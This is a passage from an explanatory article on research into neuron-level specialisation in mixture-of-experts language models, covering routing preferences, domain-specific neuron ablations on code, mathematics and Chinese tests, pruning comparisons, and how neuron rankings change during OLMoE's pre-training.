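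which comes to 28.9 per cent in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 39.9 per cent in OLMoE. The actual figures are 16.3 and 23.7 per cent. Chance differences between texts account for some of the shortfall, but samples from the same group differ by chance as well and still agree far more. Different subjects therefore use partly different neurons inside the experts that they share.

### Why an expert can look both specialized and mixed

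To connect neurons with routing, Zhou and colleagues picked out the neurons selected for only one of the nine groups. They call an expert enriched for a group if the group's share of these exclusive neurons is higher in that expert than in the whole layer, by more than chance would produce. On average, 13 to 23 per cent of a layer's experts were enriched for a given group, and these experts held 66 to 83 per cent of the group's exclusive neurons.

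The routers also chose these experts more often on new text from the same group. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they filled 40 per cent of the active-expert slots on text from their own group and 14 per cent on other text. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the shares were much closer, at 27 and 23 per cent. An expert with many mathematics neurons tends to run more often on mathematics, but it also runs on other subjects, where its other neurons contribute more. Depending on the mix of neurons in each expert, a count of expert use could show a clear preference for a subject or hardly any. This would reconcile the two sides of the 2024 dispute.

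The six models do not include Mixtral, which showed the least preference in 2024. *Dropping Experts, Recombining Neurons* (2025) compared neurons across Mixtral's experts and found that the experts were clearly distinct in the first layer but less so in deeper ones. That fits the explanation, although the paper compared the neurons' parameters, not the subjects on which they are active.

The score also correlates with routing partly because it grows with the number of tokens an expert receives. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for this, the median correlation between enrichment and routing preference fell from a range of 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38. The correlation also concerns only "domain experts", the term *What Gets Activated* (2026) uses for experts that the router prefers for a subject. It does not cover "driver experts", whose disturbance changes performance on that subject.

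### Removing one domain's neurons

To test whether the models need these neurons, Zhou and colleagues zeroed the top 10 per cent of routed neurons in every layer, for one group of text at a time. The table shows some of the scores before and after, in per cent. HellaSwag asks which of four endings best continues a short text, and C-Eval is a set of Chinese exam questions with four options.

| Test | Neurons removed | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | OLMoE |
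|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 87.2 → 0 | 96.3 → 0 | 37.2 → 0 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics, written | 76.4 → 0 | 96.7 → 0.9 | 68.2 → 0 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics, multiple choice | 76.4 → 0 | 96.7 → 1.1 | 68.2 → 0 |
| C-Eval | Chinese, written | 83.4 → 29.7 | 83.6 → 76.4 | 37.4 → 24.1 |
| C-Eval | Chinese, multiple choice | 83.4 → 26.8 | 83.6 → 40.0 | 37.4 → 24.2 |
| HellaSwag | Chat, written | 77.6 → 34.4 | 83.5 → 77.8 | 80.8 → 44.8 |

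In all six models, removing the code neurons reduced scores on HumanEval and MBPP to at most 0.40 per cent, and removing either set of mathematics neurons reduced GSM8K scores to at most 1.06 per cent. In one exception, removing the neurons for medical multiple choice raised Qwen1.5-MoE's score on medical research questions from 14.6 to 46.4 per cent. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, so the score rose because its most common answer changed, not because it became better at medicine.

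Removing the 10 per cent of neurons with the lowest scores over all subjects kept the code and mathematics results within five points of the original. A small effect is unsurprising there, because those neurons were chosen for being unimportant. Removing a random 10 per cent is a better comparison. It lowered results by at most 15.9 points on any test, so the choice of neurons matters more than their number.

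The random control is milder than it looks because it removes about a tenth of the neurons in every expert, while the neurons selected for one subject come largely from a few experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, selecting 6.25 per cent of a layer's neurons includes 41 per cent of the neurons in the most affected tenth of experts, and selecting 12.5 per cent includes 71 per cent. The 10 per cent ablation therefore disables a large part of these experts, which could cause most of the damage. Removing the selected neurons only from these experts, and separately only from the others, would show whether the selected neurons outside the most affected tenth matter.

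### Is the damage specific?

Each set of neurons is necessary for the tests in its own domain, but these results don't show whether removing a set leaves other abilities mostly intact. Zhou and colleagues gave each altered model only the tests that matched the neurons they had removed. They did not test the model without code neurons on mathematics, or the model without mathematics neurons on Chinese.

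There is reason to expect damage to other subjects too, because the sets overlap and neurons important to several subjects stayed in each one. At 6.25 per cent selection, only 28 to 40 per cent of a set's neurons are exclusive to it, and at 12.5 per cent only 19 to 25 per cent are, so most of the neurons removed by the ablation were also important to at least one other group. Removing the neurons for multiple-choice mathematics also ruined GSM8K performance as thoroughly as removing those for written mathematics, although the two formats usually share only about a third of their neurons. Removing another subject's set might have the same effect.

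Super experts are a further problem in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They produce very large outputs at the first token, which should give some of their neurons a high score on any text and would therefore put those neurons in all nine sets. Removing the model's three super experts is enough to ruin its programming and mathematics, so its collapse here may have little to do with either subject.

Results from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are some evidence that the damage is not completely general. The model lost only 6 points on HellaSwag and 7 on C-Eval when Zhou and colleagues removed the neurons for written chat and written Chinese. But both tests are multiple choice, which makes them harder to disrupt than programming.

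Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, show what a direct test would look like. For each of 46 tasks, they disrupted the most important 0.1 per cent of neurons and tested the model on all the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 per cent on tasks from the same domain and 2.5 per cent on tasks from other domains. Their result does not carry over to the nine sets here, because they did not study experts and the share of neurons they disrupted was a hundredth as large. Arithmetic and code both belong to their broad domain of formal reasoning and share many neurons, which is another reason to suspect that removing code neurons would harm performance in mathematics.

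### Keeping the neurons for one task

Another part of the study gives some evidence of specificity. Zhou and colleagues compared their pruning method with Fisher pruning, an existing method that scores neurons by how strongly small changes in their parameters affect the loss on sample problems. Fisher pruning keeps the top-scoring half of the neurons in every expert. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when the neurons were chosen using GSM8K or MBPP.

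| Model | GSM8K, neurons chosen on GSM8K | GSM8K, neurons chosen on MBPP | MBPP, neurons chosen on GSM8K | MBPP, neurons chosen on MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 45.3 | 2.3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 87.3 | 63.8 | 21.2 | 61.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 38.9 | 20.2 | 1.2 | 10.8 |
| OLMoE | 46.2 | 26.5 | 0.8 | 14.0 |

In all six models, each choice of neurons worked better for its own task. Because every expert keeps exactly half its neurons, the difference must come from which neurons remain within the experts. In Qwen3.6, the two choices gave almost the same MMLU score, 65.9 and 66.7 per cent, so neither was better overall. Mathematics and programming therefore depend on partly different neurons within the same experts, at least when half of the neurons are missing.

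Zhou and colleagues' pruning method ranks all the neurons in a layer together, using scores from eleven groups of text, so the number kept can vary between experts. When they added up each neuron's scores and kept 75 per cent of the neurons, the models retained 91 to 98 per cent of their performance. Whether it is better to select neurons or whole experts can depend on the task. Unpruned, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 79.5 per cent on MMLU and 88.0 on MBPP. It scored 73.3 and 4.0 with half its neurons left, and 50.2 and 85.2 with half its experts left, chosen by REAP.

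The sample text may explain much of this contrast. When Zhou and colleagues chose the neurons using only written text, the MBPP score rose from 4.0 to 66.8 per cent. Expert boundaries also still help predict which neurons the method keeps. When it removes half of the neurons, the best half of each layer's experts, taken whole, would contain 76 to 89 per cent of those that remain.

### Stable experts, changing neurons

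Zhou and colleagues also compared neuron scores across 34 successive checkpoints of OLMoE's pre-training. The median rank correlation from one checkpoint to the next was 0.939 for neurons and 0.990 for experts, with each expert's score being the sum of its neurons' scores.

An expert's total score can stay the same while its neurons' scores change. If one neuron's score falls from 3 to 1 and another's rises from 1 to 3, the total stays at 4. Summing also averages out random error, so expert rankings would look steadier than neuron rankings even if neurons and experts changed equally. But random error doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers picked 240 cases in which at most 5 per cent of the routing moved between experts but the neuron rankings changed noticeably. In 209 of them, this pattern also appeared on new text. The largest 1 per cent of neuron changes in these cases went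 in the same direction on the new text 89 per cent of the time.

Expert rankings are stable only over short intervals. Their small changes add up over pre-training, and between the first and last checkpoints the correlation was only 0.43 for experts, compared with 0.34 for neurons. Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast between layers and neurons during OLMoE's pre-training. The importance of whole layers settled within 100,000 steps, but only about 13 per cent of the most important neurons kept that status from step 100,000 to step 300,000.

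The separation between subjects, by contrast, appears early and persists. After 20 billion of OLMoE's 5 trillion training tokens, the overlap within groups of text already exceeded the overlap between groups by 50 percentage points, and the gap stayed between 48 and 50 points for the rest of pre-training. The neurons that separate the subjects changed during that time, so a map of mathematics neurons made halfway through would soon be out of date. Once developers have fine-tuned the model on example answers, later training hardly alters the rankings, so a map made then should stay roughly valid in the released model.
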